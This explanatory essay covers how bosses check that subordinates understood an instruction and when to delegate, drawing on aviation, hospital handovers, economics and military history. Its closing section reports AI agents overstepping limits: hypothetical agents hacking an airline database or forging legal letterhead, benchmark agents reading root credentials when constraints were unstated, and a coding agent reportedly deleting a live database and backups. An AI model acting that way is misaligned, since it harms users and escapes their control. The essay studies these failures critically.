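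Repeating a number doesn't prove that both people attach the same meaning to it. A controller told a pilot to turn to heading 270, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller thought the pilot was turning from heading 310, but he was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000, and he came too close to another aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that pilots say what each number refers to, for example "climbing to 230". The office equivalent is for the subordinate to restate the instruction in his own words, because repeating the boss's words leaves any ambiguity in place.

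### A correct readback at Haneda

On 2 January 2024 a Japanese coast guard plane was waiting to leave Tokyo's Haneda airport with supplies for earthquake victims. The controller told the crew, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is a place to stop before the runway, and "number one" meant they would take off first. The crew answered, "Taxi to holding point C5 JA722A No. 1, Thank you," according to the transcript in AJOT's *Japan crash probe points to taxiing plane out of position*.

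The coast guard crew read the instruction back correctly, but their plane went past the holding point and stopped on the runway. About 74 seconds after it crossed the marking, a Japan Airlines jet hit it while landing. Five of the six people on the coast guard plane died, and all 379 people on the jet got out.

The captain, who survived, remembered the controller telling him to line up on the runway and wait. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) recounts that he thought he was first because the controllers knew he was carrying relief supplies and had given him priority. The controller did know about the supplies, but had decided that a transport flight didn't need priority. The readback could not have revealed that the two men had drawn opposite conclusions from the same fact.

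The first officer had read back the instruction to go to the holding point, but he also ran the checklist that crews use after getting permission to enter the runway. The Japan Transport Safety Board's second interim report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), lists this among the points the Board was still analysing, along with the captain's fatigue and the tower's monitoring of the runway. The Board had not yet determined the cause, so it would be wrong to blame the collision on the captain's guess alone.

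Still, the crew's actions gave a clue that their words did not. To catch this kind of error, somebody has to watch what the subordinate does, especially just before a step that is hard to undo. The museum director could ask to see the shortened list before her assistant deletes anything.

### Briefing the plan back

Armies ask subordinates to do more than repeat their orders. In *I Don't Know What I've Said*, Crissman describes two checks he used as an American battalion commander in Iraq in 2007, when his task force of 850 soldiers was preparing to secure a city. One was a *confirmation brief*. Straight after giving the order, he gathered his six subordinate commanders around a map, and each explained why the operation mattered, what his unit had to do, what the neighbouring units would be doing, and what success would look like.

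The *backbrief* came after the subordinates had had time to plan. Crissman visited each of them to hear how and when they would carry out the task, who would help, and what might go wrong. Most had built a model of their part of the city to show him.

The confirmation brief catches a misheard task or a misunderstood purpose before anyone has spent time on it. The backbrief catches a bad plan made by someone who understood the order, or a task that two units have each left to the other. Crissman also changed his guidance after listening to his commanders, so the checks exposed gaps in his order as well as in their understanding.

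He says that a confirmation brief takes a few minutes and often saves hours or days of wasted effort. That is plausible, but he measured neither the time spent nor the time saved, and a successful operation can't show how it would have gone without the briefings. Gathering everyone around one map also weakens the check, because the sixth commander to speak has already heard five acceptable answers and can give a good one without having understood the order. A boss who wants to test understanding should hear some people separately.

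The company commanders in Shattuck's study had also briefed their orders back, but the briefings covered the original plan. Once that plan no longer fitted, by his count only about a third of their decisions matched what their battalion commanders wanted. Two people can agree on every step of a plan and still disagree about which part to give up when something goes wrong.

A backbrief can test this if the boss adds a few "what if" questions. Shattuck suggested a more thorough version for training. A unit's second-in-command writes three to five situations that upset the plan, then films the commander and each subordinate separately as they reason aloud about what to do. Afterwards they watch the recordings together. The commander commits to an answer before she hears theirs, which makes it harder to accept a different one just because it sounds sensible.

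It would have taken the museum director two minutes to question her subordinate about the instruction. Asking "What will you do with people who have died?" wouldn't have helped much, because both of them would have given the same answer. She could have saved the records by asking "What if the auditors ask for someone you've removed?", but only if she had thought of the auditors, and she hadn't when she wrote the instruction. A backbrief works better when the subordinate describes each step, because hearing "then I delete the rest" might remind her of them.

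### Handing over patients

Hospitals provide the best evidence that a structured check can reduce harm. When one doctor's shift ends, another takes over the patients and has to learn in a few minutes what matters about each. I-PASS is a memory aid for this conversation, and its letters stand for illness, patient, actions, situation and synthesis. The departing doctor says how severe the illness is, sums up the patient's case and lists what needs doing. In the situation step, the departing doctor explains what might go wrong and what to do then, which is close to answering a "what if" question. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor summarises what they have heard.

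Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested the I-PASS handoff programme with trainee doctors in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. The hospitals introduced it with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. The researchers counted errors before and after, across 10,740 admissions.

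Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23 percent), and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 (30 percent). That is one fewer error for about every 18 admissions and one fewer case of preventable harm for about every 71.

The study had no control group, as Soon stresses in *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?*, so other changes at the hospitals could have caused some of the improvement. Harm that doctors could not have prevented did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, because such harm would probably have fallen too if the hospitals had been treating healthier patients in the second period.

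It is harder to tell which part of the programme helped, because the hospitals introduced all the steps and the training together. The synthesis is the only step that checks what the receiver understood. A fixed structure also helps doctors remember important points, as *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* notes, so some of the benefit may come from giving information in a sensible order rather than from checking understanding.

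People may not keep using a handover format once they have it. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls sustaining compliance the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors. Even good handovers may not produce visible benefits for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 written handovers and found improvement in eight of nine elements after 18 months. Readmissions and the complications they examined, such as urinary infections, did not change significantly, though these may depend on many things besides the handover.

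A synthesis also won't reveal an error that both doctors share. If the departing doctor has the wrong diagnosis, the incoming doctor can summarise it perfectly and still treat the wrong disease. Somebody has to check the summary against the patient, just as somebody at the museum has to check the new list against the donors.

### How much checking is too much

Bosses delegate to save time, so a subordinate who checks everything can take up more time than he saves. Suppose the museum assistant gets 20 instructions a week and has a 10 percent chance of misreading each. Misreading any one of 18 of them would waste half an hour, while misreading either of the other two would waste 40 hours. To keep things simple, suppose also that a check takes ten minutes and always catches a misreading.

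| What he checks | Hours spent checking | Expected hours lost to mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Everything | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| The two important tasks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Checking everything is much better than checking nothing, but it takes almost three times as many hours as checking only the two important tasks. The assistant may not know which two those are, just as he didn't know that the auditors needed the old records. The director is usually the better judge of how much harm a mistake would do, so she should mark the important tasks, for instance by writing "tell me your plan before you start this one", which also spares him the embarrassment of asking.

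Questions needn't take long where people are used to asking them. In the Kansas City recordings, pilots asked controllers to repeat something 28 times, about three times as often as they read something back wrongly. Starmer and colleagues found that I-PASS improved safety "without a negative effect on workflow". But these are short exchanges with a fixed form, and a conversation about what the director means by "active" could take longer than ten minutes.

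The objection is strongest when everyone is busy. Lennertz and colleagues found that the radio was in use 35 percent of the time on average and 64 percent in the busiest hour. The busiest periods came with bad weather and heavy traffic, when pilots were most likely to need something. But hurrying creates more mistakes. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, pilots misread or asked about 5 percent of instructions when the controller spoke at 156 words a minute, and 12 percent at 210. A manager who rushes her instructions because she has no time for questions will probably get more questions or more mistakes.

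Too much checking can also weaken each check. A director will listen more carefully to two summaries a week than to 20. If she hears 20 and they are usually correct, she may stop listening, as air traffic controllers sometimes do with readbacks, and approve one that is wrong.

For small, reversible tasks, the assistant can state his guess and carry on. "I'll make a copy for the mailing and leave the full list alone, unless you'd rather I didn't" takes him ten seconds to write, and his boss has to reply only if he is wrong. But if she doesn't reply, she may agree with him or she may not have read the message. He can safely make a copy either way, but he should wait for an answer before he deletes anything.

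## When it is better to let the subordinate decide

Suppose a pipe bursts above the museum's storeroom at two in the morning, while the assistant is on duty and the director is on a long flight. The assistant can see which shelves are getting wet. He may misjudge which objects she would save first, but almost anything he does will be better than waiting for her to land. She would be furious if he moved nothing while he tried to reach her.

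Letting a subordinate decide makes the most sense when he knows something the boss doesn't and has no time to tell her. With more time, he could usually describe the facts and let her choose. If he knew no more than she did, she could have left instructions in advance.

Some knowledge is also hard to pass on. A conservator may be able to tell by touch that a canvas is about to flake, but the director would learn little from reading a description of the feeling. Even when the facts are easy to describe and nobody is in a hurry, the boss may not be able to rely on what her subordinate tells her.

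### Why advice loses information

Suppose the museum has a grant to repair its paintings and textiles. The conservator has inspected both collections and knows what share of the money should go to textiles. To the director, every share from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The loss from spending the wrong share is the square of the error, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. The conservator is fond of textiles and always wants their share to be 0.1 higher than the director would if she knew the facts. Economists call this 0.1 his bias.

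If she lets him decide, he overspends by 0.1 every time, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01. If she decides without asking him, her best choice is 0.5, and the loss averages 1/12, or about 0.083.

She could also ask for his advice and then decide. But if she believed any figure he gave, he would add 0.1 to the true one. If she expected this and subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser in this position reveals only a range that contains the truth.

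With a bias of 0.1, the conservator can credibly say only whether the right share is above or below 0.3. The director then spends 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the right share is exactly 0.3, the conservator would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he has no reason to lie on either side of the line. *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the equation for finding this dividing point.

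The average loss is now (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12, or about 0.031. This is much better than ignoring him, but three times as bad as letting him decide. The conservator also does worse, with a loss of about 0.041 from the two vague messages. If she could trust him to be honest, his loss would be only 0.01, because she would spend the right share, which is 0.1 away from the share he prefers.

The subordinate can convey less as his bias grows. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) uses a rule from Crawford and Sobel under which he can convey three ranges only if his bias is below about 0.083, and two only if it is below 0.25. With a bias of 0.3, the boss learns nothing from his advice, so she spends 0.5 and loses 0.083. If she let him decide, she would lose 0.3², or 0.09, so she does slightly better by deciding without him.

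Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a boss should delegate to a better-informed subordinate rather than ask for his advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the grant example, when the conservator can convey two ranges, taking his advice always loses 1/48 more than letting him decide. Delegation remains better until his bias reaches about 0.289, the square root of 1/12.

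Her uncertainty matters as much as his bias. If she knew that the right share was between 0.4 and 0.6, her average loss from deciding alone would be only about 0.003. She should then decide herself, even though a bias of 0.1 was small enough to justify delegating when she knew nothing.

Other economists have found exceptions to Dessein's result. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering can make the junior more willing to reveal what he knows, and for some levels of disagreement this arrangement works better than delegation.

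The expert may also have to choose what to investigate. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who will make the decision learns which option he prefers. An expert who has to persuade someone else may have a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both of them, and then asking for his advice works better than letting him decide. The director might therefore let the conservator decide if the conservator has already inspected everything, but keep the decision if the conservator hasn't started and could spend all his time on the textiles.

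### Freedom up to a limit

The director can give the subordinate limited freedom. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1977 that in this kind of problem the boss does best to let the subordinate choose anything up to a cap (Ball and Gao, 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*).

In the grant example, the best cap is 1 minus the conservator's bias. If his bias is 0.3, he may spend up to 0.7 on textiles, and he reaches that cap whenever the right share is above 0.4. Right shares between 0.4 and 1 average 0.7, so the cap is what the director would choose if she knew only that he wanted to spend at least that much.

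| Conservator's bias | Loss if he decides freely | Loss if she decides after his advice | Loss if he decides up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 (cap of 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 (cap of 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 (cap of 0.7) |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 (cap of 0.6) |

At a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to 0.5, which is what the director would have spent anyway, so the conservator has no useful freedom left. At smaller biases, she does better by capping his spending than by giving him full freedom or deciding herself. With a bias of 0.3, her loss is slightly higher under complete delegation than if she decides alone, but about a third lower with the cap.

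The director has to keep her promise, though. If he spends 0.5 and she knows his bias is 0.3, she can work out that the right share was 0.2 and will be tempted to correct him. Once he expects this, he will choose a different figure, and she will no longer be able to work out the right one. This may help explain why Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The subordinate has to guess what she will accept under a veto, whereas he knows in advance what he may do under a cap.

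Sometimes the boss should forbid a middle option. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, give the example of jurors who can't tell whether a defendant committed murder and want to compromise by convicting on a lesser charge. The judge prevents this compromise by instructing them to convict on the lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

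Ball and Gao find that forbidding middle options can also help when the subordinate still has to do the research. A conservator with a bias of 0.1 who hadn't inspected anything would spend 0.6 on textiles, his preferred share on average. If the director rules out shares close to 0.6, a conservator who stays ignorant has to choose a share he likes less, so he has more reason to inspect the collections. Under some assumptions about the effort research takes, the director even does better with a slightly biased subordinate than with an unbiased one, because she can make ignorance unpleasant for him with less harm to herself.

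### Loyal but mistaken

In these models, the subordinate knows what the boss wants but prefers something else. By Shattuck's strict count, company commanders' decisions matched their superiors' in 34 percent of cases, but the commanders weren't necessarily trying to get their own way when their decisions differed.

The grant example can also illustrate this problem, with an extension that is not in the published models. Suppose the conservator wants exactly what the director wants but misreads her goal. She cares most about objects that visitors will see, but he thinks she cares most about the oldest ones. As a result, he sometimes spends too much on textiles and sometimes too little, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3.

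The average squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, the same loss as from a conservator who knows her wishes perfectly but has a bias of 0.3. She would do slightly better by ignoring the loyal conservator and spending 0.5.

Loyalty does help if the subordinate can send his boss the facts. He has no reason to exaggerate, so he can give her his inspection report and let her choose. If the report contains what she needs and she understands it, she picks the right share and the loss disappears. The argument for letting a loyal subordinate act alone therefore depends on how long it would take to tell her and how much attention she would have to give the report.

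Suppose that sending the report, reading it and waiting for an answer is as bad for the museum as a loss of 0.02. If the conservator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the director should ask for the report, because it prevents a loss of 0.09. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, she should let him decide, because his errors will lose her only 0.01. A flood in the store could make waiting so harmful that even a conservator who often misreads her should act.

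Limits help here as well. If the misreadings follow a normal distribution and the director rules out any share below 0.25 or above 0.75, the average loss falls from 0.09 to about 0.046. She sometimes rules out the right answer, but she prevents his worst mistakes, and he now does better than she would by deciding uninformed.

She may find it hard to tell which kind of conservator she has. A biased one errs in the same direction every time, while a loyal one who misreads her errs in both directions. But if a loyal conservator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average after nine decisions will still typically be about 0.1 away from zero, so she could easily mistake him for someone with a small preference for textiles.

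### Who really decides

A boss can keep the right to decide and still have little influence over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. A director who approves every exhibition has formal authority, but if she knows nothing about the proposals and signs whatever the curator gives her, the curator has real authority.

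A boss may be right to sign off on her subordinate's choice. If she trusts him enough to think his choices are usually good, overruling him at random would only make things worse. He loses real authority when she investigates for herself and finds an option she prefers.

The possibility that she will overrule him also makes him less willing to look for good exhibitions, because his work is wasted whenever she does. Giving him the formal right to decide encourages him to look, but she then has to accept his choice even when she knows of a better one. Aghion and Tirole's theory is mainly about this trade-off.

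Suppose the director's favourite exhibition would be worth £100,000 to her, and she has a 50 percent chance of finding it herself. The curator's favourite would be worth £90,000 to her on average. Her favourite would be worth only a fifth as much to him as his own. Suppose also that the harder he looks, the more likely he is to find a good exhibition, and that his chance of finding one equals the share of his possible benefit that depends on looking.

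If the boss keeps the right to decide, her subordinate's search matters only in the half of cases where she hasn't found anything, so he searches only hard enough to have a 50 percent chance of success. She can expect 0.5 × £100,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 × £90,000, or £72,500. If he has the right to decide, a successful search always gets him his favourite. If his search fails, he gets her favourite half the time and nothing otherwise, which on average is worth a tenth as much to him as his own favourite. The other 90 percent depends on his search, so he searches hard enough to have a 90 percent chance of success. She can then expect 0.9 × £90,000 + 0.1 × 0.5 × £100,000, or £86,000.

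She should therefore delegate to this curator. If his favourite were worth only £60,000 to her, she should keep the decision, because she could expect £65,000 by keeping it and £59,000 by delegating it.

A boss who keeps formal authority can still leave real authority to her staff by being busy. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she always does best to take on more subordinates than she would if she ignored the effect on their initiative. She can't supervise them all closely, so they know she will rarely overrule them. Promising to take time off instead wouldn't work, because she could always come back to the office.

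This argument leaves out misunderstandings. If a director is too busy to overrule her curator, she is also too busy to hear what he thinks she asked for. Her workload may encourage a curator who understands her to work harder, but it may also let one who has misunderstood her continue with the wrong work for months.

Urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, the boss has less to gain from investigating a proposal and is more likely to approve it without much thought. Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate might therefore delay proposing a project the boss would dislike, although a late proposal could make her suspicious. So a boss should find out whether the subordinate caused the delay before she accepts that there is no time to ask.

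They also describe *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate can start without approval and the boss can stop him later, at some loss to herself. She then intervenes only when his choice is bad enough to justify that loss. This works well for an exhibition that she can still cancel in the planning stage. It would not protect the donor records, because stopping the assistant after he has deleted them would not bring them back.

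A boss who keeps formal authority may also hear less from her subordinate. If their goals are very different, he may withhold information that would help her overrule him, whereas a subordinate with the right to decide can share it safely. When their goals are close, he may be happy for her to know more.

### How armies came to delegate

Armies delegated decisions in battle long before economists modeled it. Shattuck (Military Review, 2000) traces mission command to *Auftragstaktik*, which the German army developed in the early 19th century in response to Napoleon's way of fighting. The army's leaders accepted that battles are confusing and, in J. L. Silva's words, "consciously traded assurance of control for assurance of self-induced action".

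Letting the subordinate decide depended on trust. The superior trusted the subordinate's judgement, and the subordinate trusted the superior to support him if he acted in good faith. Senior commanders also knew each of their subordinates well. An army that copies the written orders without this trust may get officers who are allowed to use their initiative but expect punishment if it goes badly.

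The Prussians were more secretive than the modern version of commander's intent suggests. *Commander's Intent*, Patterson's history of the idea in the US Army, says German commanders shared their overall intentions only with those who needed to know them. They feared that knowing too much might distract subordinates when plans changed, or damage morale. Eben Swift, the American officer who brought the idea to the United States, wrote in 1906 that only the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions. Staff officers at important points on the battlefield would issue orders in the commander's name.

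Shattuck writes that commander's intent entered US doctrine in 1982, in the army's main operations manual. The army had centralised decisions in the 1970s, and failures such as the attempted hostage rescue in Iran had persuaded it to give more power to commanders on the spot. But Patterson found that the army's first formal doctrine, published in 1905, already had a paragraph for the "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Ryan, in *Initiative and Intent*, writes more accurately that the idea "regained prominence" in 1982.

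Ryan also found that the emphasis on intent has risen and fallen with opinions about decentralised command. An army may adopt mission command because its last failure came from too much control, then return to tighter control after coordination fails, without measuring whether either works better on average.

### From Trafalgar to Sinai

Advocates of mission command like to cite Nelson's victory over the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805. *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, a Marine Corps article by Irion and Callison, says that Nelson expected his captains to lose sight of his signals in the fighting, so he explained his plan beforehand and let them engage as they saw fit if that happened. He also told them that a captain couldn't go far wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's.

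This was a good instruction because it gave captains a sensible default when they had no other information. The default was sensible partly because British crews were better trained and could expect to win a fight at close range. The same instruction could have been disastrous for a weaker fleet. Irion and Callison choose examples of success to encourage officers to use their initiative, so their examples don't show how often such instructions fail.

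The Israeli general Moshe Dayan was less satisfied with the results in the Sinai campaign of 1956. By his own account, he could point out the Suez Canal to a unit commander on a map, tell him to be there in 48 hours, and forbid him to ask for more men, arms or vehicles during the fighting. This gave commanders a clear goal and much freedom, but Dayan could then do little to influence the battle. Shattuck recounts that an entire brigade once watched while two others fought to capture an objective.

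Dayan later wrote that, with so much improvisation and no strong control, "our capacity for misadventure [was] limitless". Each brigade commander could understand his own task perfectly and still fail to help his neighbour. The grant example doesn't show this problem, because the conservator's choice doesn't depend on what another conservator is doing at the same time.

Some of the trouble came from subordinates who exceeded their permission. Ariel Sharon, a paratroop brigade commander, had permission to send a patrol into the Mitla Pass but sent a much larger force. The Egyptians ambushed it, and 38 Israelis died. Sharon's men eventually took the position and then withdrew. The attack was substitution because Sharon called it a patrol, which hid his decision from the general staff.

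Israel still captured most of the Sinai in about a week. Egypt was also withdrawing troops to face a British and French attack on the canal, so we can't learn much about Dayan's methods from the victory. His freer commanders may have moved faster than closely supervised ones would have, and he may have thought the extra speed was worth some of the confusion.

### Two decisions at Gettysburg

At the battle of Gettysburg, in the American Civil War, a subordinate's initiative famously succeeded and a discretionary order led to a famous dispute. On 2 July 1863, Gouverneur Warren, the Union army's chief engineer, found that Little Round Top, a hill at the southern end of the Union line, was almost undefended. He asked for troops, and George Sykes, a corps commander, sent an officer to find James Barnes, who commanded one of Sykes's divisions.

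Before finding Barnes, the officer met Colonel Strong Vincent, who led one of Barnes's brigades. Vincent asked what the order was, learned that Sykes wanted a brigade on the hill, and took his own there without waiting for Barnes. His men arrived only minutes before the Confederates attacked. They held the hill with the help of reinforcements, and Vincent died of his wounds.

This conversation is known mainly from an account that Vincent's bugler, Oliver Norton, published decades later. Historians disagree about whether losing the hill would have lost the battle, but Vincent's brigade kept the Confederates off it when a few minutes mattered.

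He also had to guess very little. He knew the corps commander wanted a brigade on that hill, and he could see there was no time to spare. His main guess was that Barnes would want him to go, which is much easier to judge than what somebody would want in a situation they never thought about.

Richard Ewell, a Confederate corps commander, had a harder problem the previous afternoon. His troops had helped drive Union soldiers through Gettysburg to Cemetery Hill. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander, told him to take the hill "if he found it practicable", but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Ewell didn't attack. Union troops strengthened the hill overnight and held it for the rest of the battle.

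After the war, several Confederate veterans, some of whom wanted to protect Lee's reputation, blamed Ewell for the defeat. The historian James McPherson thought that Ewell's predecessor, Stonewall Jackson, who had died that May, would have found the attack practicable. Another historian, Gary Gallagher, defended Ewell's decision as reasonable. Ewell's men were tired and disorganised, one of his divisions had not arrived, and Lee had no troops to support him.

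Nobody can settle whether the attack would have worked, but the order was poor either way, because Lee gave Ewell two aims that could conflict and didn't tell him which mattered more. "Practicable" was too weak a word if Lee badly wanted the hill, but Ewell did what he was told if Lee mainly wanted to avoid a large battle. Jackson might have read the same words as a polite command, since he was used to Lee's way of giving orders.

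Lee was also near enough for Ewell to ask him. Ewell sent a message asking for support, and Lee replied that he had none to give but still wanted the hill if possible. Lee didn't say how much Ewell should risk to take it. He would have given more useful guidance by saying how many casualties the hill was worth, or by telling Ewell to attack only if he could avoid drawing in the rest of the army.

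These cases can't show how often initiative works. Historians remember Vincent because he reached the hill in time, and few people would have heard of a colonel who took his brigade to the wrong hill and made no difference. The cases do suggest that discretion works better when the subordinate knows which aim comes first.

### Experts who work within fixed limits

Nuclear plants, airliners and aircraft carriers all employ experts who see things their managers can't and may have only seconds to act. The organisations that run them still set some limits in advance, even though these might seem good places to let people decide freely.

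American nuclear reactors run under technical specifications, which limit such things as temperature, pressure and how long a safety system may be out of service, and prescribe what operators must do when they cross a limit. Operators use their judgement within those limits. In an emergency, federal rules let them depart from the specifications if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate action that the specifications allow. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the plant must tell the regulator within an hour.

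The pilot in command of an American aircraft has more freedom. The pilot may break the general flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but must send a written report afterwards if the aviation authority asks for one. In both cases, the expert can set aside a rule that fits the situation badly but can't keep quiet about it, which is an important difference from Sharon's patrol.

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied US aircraft carriers in the 1980s, found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop flight operations without asking a superior. The navy would not punish the sailor for an honest mistake. A needless stop may delay flights by a few minutes, while a missed danger may lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew, so it makes sense to let almost anyone stop a launch but restrict who can order one.

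A fixed limit is useful only if people follow it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft isn't flying steadily by a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, found that crews did so in only about 3 percent of the approaches where they should have. Most of the crews who continued landed safely, which probably made the rule seem less important each time. Nuclear reactors partly avoid this problem because they have systems that shut them down automatically when certain measurements pass set limits.

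Limits can also be wrong, because the people who write them can't foresee every emergency. A rule that prevents ten accidents may contribute to another. But a manager can study a limit calmly, ask experts to criticise it and change it before the next emergency. She has much less chance to examine a guess that somebody makes during one.

### Conditions that favour delegation

Under Aghion and Tirole's theory, a boss has more reason to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to her and a lot to the subordinate, and decisions in areas where she has little experience. Companies often divide work in a way that fits this. Headquarters tends to keep advertising and union bargaining, which affect the whole firm, while divisions handle their own purchasing and manufacturing. This split makes sense because, as Dayan's brigades show, people who make good local decisions may not see how those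 decisions affect each other.

*Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting* (Boot, Milbourn and Thakor, 2002) adds that a boss should decide for herself when she already has a very strong opinion about a project. An analyst's report is then unlikely to change her mind, and an analyst worried about his career may simply agree with her.

A subordinate also has to be ready to decide. Ryan lists three conditions for initiative in an army: soldiers must be willing and able to use it, the commander must give them the authority, and they must know enough to act in a useful direction. Managers often provide only the authority, since they can grant it in one sentence. It takes them longer to teach someone the job, explain the goal, and show by their reaction to honest mistakes that they meant what they said.

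The hardest decisions to assign are both urgent and important, like moving the collection out of a flooding store. The director has reason to keep these decisions because they are important, but they may be too urgent to wait for her. She can still decide some things in advance. She can give the assistant a list of the ten objects to save first and explain that she chose them because they are irreplaceable, so that he can judge what to do if he can't reach one. She can let him spend up to £5,000 on emergency help without asking, and forbid anyone to enter the store until the power is off. Then she can walk through the store with him and ask what he would carry out first.

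## AI agents that fill in what the user left out

The museum director can leave her assistant with a list of ten objects and a spending limit because he already knows most of what she hasn't told him. He knows, for example, not to take a neighbour's van to move the paintings. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as files, a web browser or a database. It has to get this knowledge from its training, its instructions and whatever it finds while it works. People still send it hurried one-line messages, and it can act on a wrong guess in seconds.

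### Too literal and too keen

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to deal with spam phone calls, and it has the phone company change the user's number. The calls stop, but few users would want that solution. Now suppose a user asks for a seat on a sold-out flight, and the agent breaks into the airline's database to force a booking. This agent understood what the user wanted, but it took a step the user never requested and wouldn't have allowed.

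Both examples come from Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), which compares such agents to the genies of folklore. The first agent complies literally and the second shows too much initiative. Schneier and Raghavan point out that these aren't opposite failures, because one botched task can involve both. In another of their examples, an agent asked to get a refund for a bad toaster sends the shop a legal threat on fake letterhead. It takes "get a refund" too literally and forges the letterhead on its own initiative. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by making agents more or less obedient.

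The proposed Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what an agent did and what a reasonable person would have taken the user's request to mean. Its name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The proposed measure leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's. Testers would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

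Schneier and Raghavan would weight each failure by the harm it would do, so ten wrong cups of coffee would count for less than one hacked booking system. They would also score whether the agent does the job, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

The Genie coefficient is still a proposal, and nobody has published one for any agent. The reasonable-person standard may also be hard to apply. A panel of judges could agree with each other and still misjudge a user, as the three subordinates in the Australian Army experiment misjudged their superior.

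### When nobody mentions the limits

Several benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, measure parts of this problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. One version gives the agent everything it needs. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files to leave alone) are vague or missing.

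They tested five models in four *harnesses*. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, giving it tools and controlling what information it receives. Each model attempted each version three times in each harness, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
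| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the instructions left out the goal, most agents failed to finish, which a user would notice. When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but only 4.7 percent of runs kept to those constraints. A user who looked only at the finished work would have had no reason to suspect a problem, just as the museum director had none when her assistant wrote "done".

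Huang and colleagues scored every version against the full set of rules, including rules they had removed from the instructions, so the 4.7 percent doesn't measure disobedience. A new employee who opens a private drawer hasn't disobeyed anyone if nobody told him it was private, though he may still deserve blame if it looked private.

Some of these tasks involved files that looked fairly private. Agents that had to create a storage area did so without touching sensitive files when they had full instructions. When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents also read an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which give complete control of a system. A careful employee would probably leave those credentials alone even without a written rule. For one pairing of model and harness, the researchers recorded exposure of secret or internal data in 134 of 141 runs without the constraints,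 compared with one in 141 with full instructions.

However, the researchers had deliberately given the agents tools that opened protected material, and an agent might reasonably assume it was meant to use them. Giving people the same tasks without the rules would show how many of the violations a sensible person would have avoided.

Agents nearly always followed the constraints when somebody wrote them down. But people often leave out what they want to avoid, as Klein found in the US Army's statements of intent.

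A buyer can't safely choose an agent by its results on complete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models when the instructions were complete, but they came fourth and fifth on average when something was missing. Switching from one harness to another also raised one model's success rate on incomplete instructions by 8.6 points and lowered another's by 8.1.

### Acting on the wrong thing

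In 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and backups while doing a job on a test system. Car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS could not work normally. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to measure how often agents act outside the scope the user intended.

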